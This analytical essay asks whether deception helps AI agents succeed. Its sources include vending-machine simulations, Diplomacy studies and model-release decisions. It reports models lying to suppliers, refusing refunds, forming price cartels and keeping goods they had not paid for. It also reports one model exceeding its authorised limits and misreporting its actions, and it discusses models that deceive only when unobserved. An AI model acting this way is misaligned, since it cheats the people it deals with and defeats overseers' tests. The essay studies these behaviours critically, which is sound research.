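False claims are too rare to explain most of Llama's gain in sales. Even if every misleading pitch won and would have lost had it been honest, those pitches would account for only 2.6 of the 5.9 percentage points by which the trained model beat an even split. The rest must come from pitches in which the checker found nothing false. On social media, Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Training seems to have made the messages more appealing in general, with deception as a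 side effect.

The gain in sales also appeared with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But both the real and the simulated shoppers only chose between two messages. They never received a product, so they could not return the watch case, post an angry review or avoid the seller next time. The experiment measures first impressions, as do the experiments in which strangers rate narcissists.

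### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a longer test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model receives $500 and a simulated vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute other goods, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that only the final bank balance counts, which gives the model a reason to cut corners.

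In the "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each gets its own score.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the models' profits alongside their conduct. Models often misstate prices by accident, so the company calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up. The balances below are averages from solo runs, while the conduct comes from both versions. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Grok is Elon Musk's competitor to both.

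| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |
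| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The models that did not lie about prices are at the top and the bottom of this table, so there is no simple relationship between lying and profit. GPT-6 Sol also won three of four arena games against Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5, but all three models deceived suppliers, so those games had no honest competitor.

Individual lies did sometimes get the agent a lower price. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the lower figures as its previous distributor's prices.

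### Misconduct or skill?

Andon Labs finds that the most profitable models keep working at a steady rate all year and buy cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Working steadily has nothing to do with scruples, and buying cheaply can involve lying but doesn't have to.

At first sight, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that honesty reduces an agent's earnings. Opus 4.8 earned much less than the previous model, Opus 4.7, which had deceived others for profit. Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8, although the model still sometimes fixed prices.

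However, most of the problems Andon Labs describes were failures of skill. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty and priced a Coke well above its competitors. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. When Andon Labs had it reason less before acting, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

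Honesty might have more to do with the difference in supplier prices. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and the quotes it invented may have helped. But GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that an honest model can still bargain hard.

Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about 30 times in the arena, while Opus 5 took part in it in every game. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5 in the solo runs, but refusing to collude cannot explain the difference, because a model running the only machine has no rivals to fix prices with.

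In the five arena games in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, but it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5, which never did. Fable 5 also once planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

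The results of an arena contest in July 2026 were closer. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that second-placed Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke two and last-placed Kimi broke one.

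Opus 5 also refunded customers only $8.54 across six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same six games, cheating customers out of refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 per game, which was less than 2% of its final balance and made little difference to the result.

GPT-6 Astra might have earned even more by lying. Models differ in skill as well as honesty, and these comparisons cannot separate the two. A better test would run one model many times, strictly forbid deception in half of the runs, and compare the balances.

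### What can a cheated customer do?

Simulated customers can do little about an agent that runs its vending machine dishonestly. They can email to demand their money back, but Andon Labs doesn't list the machine's record on refunds among the influences on sales, which are the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. In the arena, customers almost always buy the cheapest option. A real vending business that kept people's money would probably lose its regular customers and perhaps its location.

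Rival models can do more, such as remember a broken truce, start a price war or report the offender to the management. But human pseudonyms hide which model runs each machine, and every game starts afresh, so no model carries a bad reputation from one game to the next. The year also ends on a fixed date, and a cheated supplier can do nothing after that.

All of these rules should favour cheats, yet the most profitable model did not lie. This suggests that skill matters far more than dishonesty in this kind of business.

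Models may also behave differently because they recognize that the business isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". According to a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, remembered details from a paper about the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. This suspicion was partly justified, since the test does include dishonest suppliers, but it led the model to place only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and came 12th.

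Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* provides a harder test by using real customers. AI models think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. Several have lost money, including one selling same-day funeral programmes, which had made two sales and lost $503. With so few sales, it is too early to tell whether honest or dishonest models do better.

### Diplomacy and broken promises

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics than running a vending machine is. Seven players each control a European country and try to capture 18 of the 34 key territories. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of how to detect lies in the game, treats deception as crucial to winning, but only if the victim doesn't notice it.

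In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations, in an anonymous online league. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average. It did so while being largely honest, because its designers had trained it to send messages that matched the moves it was planning. Critics later found games in which it had misled its allies.

Cicero was built for this one game, but general-purpose language models can now play it without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), such models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player's move or join an attack. They kept more of their promises to defend someone or stay neutral, which are easier to keep. They also betrayed immediate neighbours more often than they betrayed other players. Neighbours are natural allies early in the game but competitors later.

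These rates do not show whether the models that broke more promises won more games. Some broken promises may also be innocent, for instance when a player has to move an army to meet an unexpected attack.

Victims have more options in Diplomacy than in the other experiments. They can't leave the board, but they can remember a betrayal, warn the other players and form a new alliance. The main thing the game lacks is consequences after it ends. In an anonymous league, a player who betrays everyone in the last round starts the next game with a clean record, whereas a politician usually has to face the same colleagues the following week.

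*Age of LLM* (2026) covers 54 matches of a two-player war game played by 15 models. With only two players, there is nobody else to warn and little reason to trust the opponent, and most matches turned into a race to launch a nuclear weapon. The models sent many diplomatic messages but almost never trusted them. They accepted a peace offer only once, and only ultimatums ever led to a victory. GPT-5.5 did best, with no defeats in seven matches, and won through consistency. Attempting fewer illegal moves was also weakly linked to winning, which again suggests that competence matters more than cunning.

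In other games, players publicly announce their moves before making them. Across the games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), language models broke these promises 56.6% of the time. The rate was almost the same in groups of three and groups of five.

The overall rate of promise-breaking does not measure ruthlessness, because a broken promise can help everyone. Suppose that one member of a group has to do a chore or all of them suffer, and that all of them announce they won't do it. A member who then does it anyway has broken a promise, but everyone is better off, including that member. The study therefore separates such cases from selfish ones, in which the promise-breaker gains at the group's expense. In some of the games, selfish promise-breaking is impossible.

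The earlier MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) tried to measure more directly how much an AI agent loses by behaving well. It consists of 134 text adventures in which the agent collects points by choosing what its character does. Agents trained only to collect points tended to behave less ethically, but the researchers could steer agents towards better behaviour without losing all of the points. The other characters respond only as the story's author wrote them, so betraying a friend had no consequences unless the author had included some. The newer simulations improve on this because the other players are often models that can react to what the agent does.

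### Can a questionnaire identify a ruthless model?

In 2022, Xingxuan Li and colleagues gave the Short Dark Triad questionnaire to several language models, including GPT-3, and the models scored above the human average. But a model can answer "It's true that I can be mean to others" without ever having been mean or kind to anyone, so the scores are not enough to show that the models had dark personalities.

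In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues found that models' descriptions of their own traits did not reliably predict what they did in other tasks. Telling a model to take on a certain personality changed how it described itself as intended, but had little consistent effect on its behaviour.

In the vending machine experiments, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". Its answers to a questionnaire about price-fixing might have shown only its disapproval.

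A model that rarely deceives in one set of tests may still deceive in another. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Within days, reports appeared that it had formed cartels and invented quotes. Both can be true, since earlier models may have been worse, but a company that wants a model to handle purchasing should watch how it bargains with suppliers.

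A model's reasons for behaving well also matter. When Opus 4.8 turned down unethical opportunities, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. The two would look alike in any test where they expected to be checked.

### Which models get released?

Outside experiments, a developer first decides whether to release an AI model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, one concerned whether it stayed within its authorised limits, and the other whether it reported its own actions properly.

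Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was due in October and that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model but cancelled it, and the model had tried to deceive the company's researchers. Dishonesty was a serious disadvantage in this case because the researchers noticed it.

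Tests of this kind select against dishonesty that they can detect. Suppose developers train 100 models, of which 80 are honest, 10 deceive people openly and 10 deceive only when nobody seems to be checking. The tests catch nine of the open deceivers but only one of the careful ones, and the developers release the other 90. Testing cuts the share of dishonest models from 20% to 11%, but nine of the ten dishonest models that reach the public are careful.
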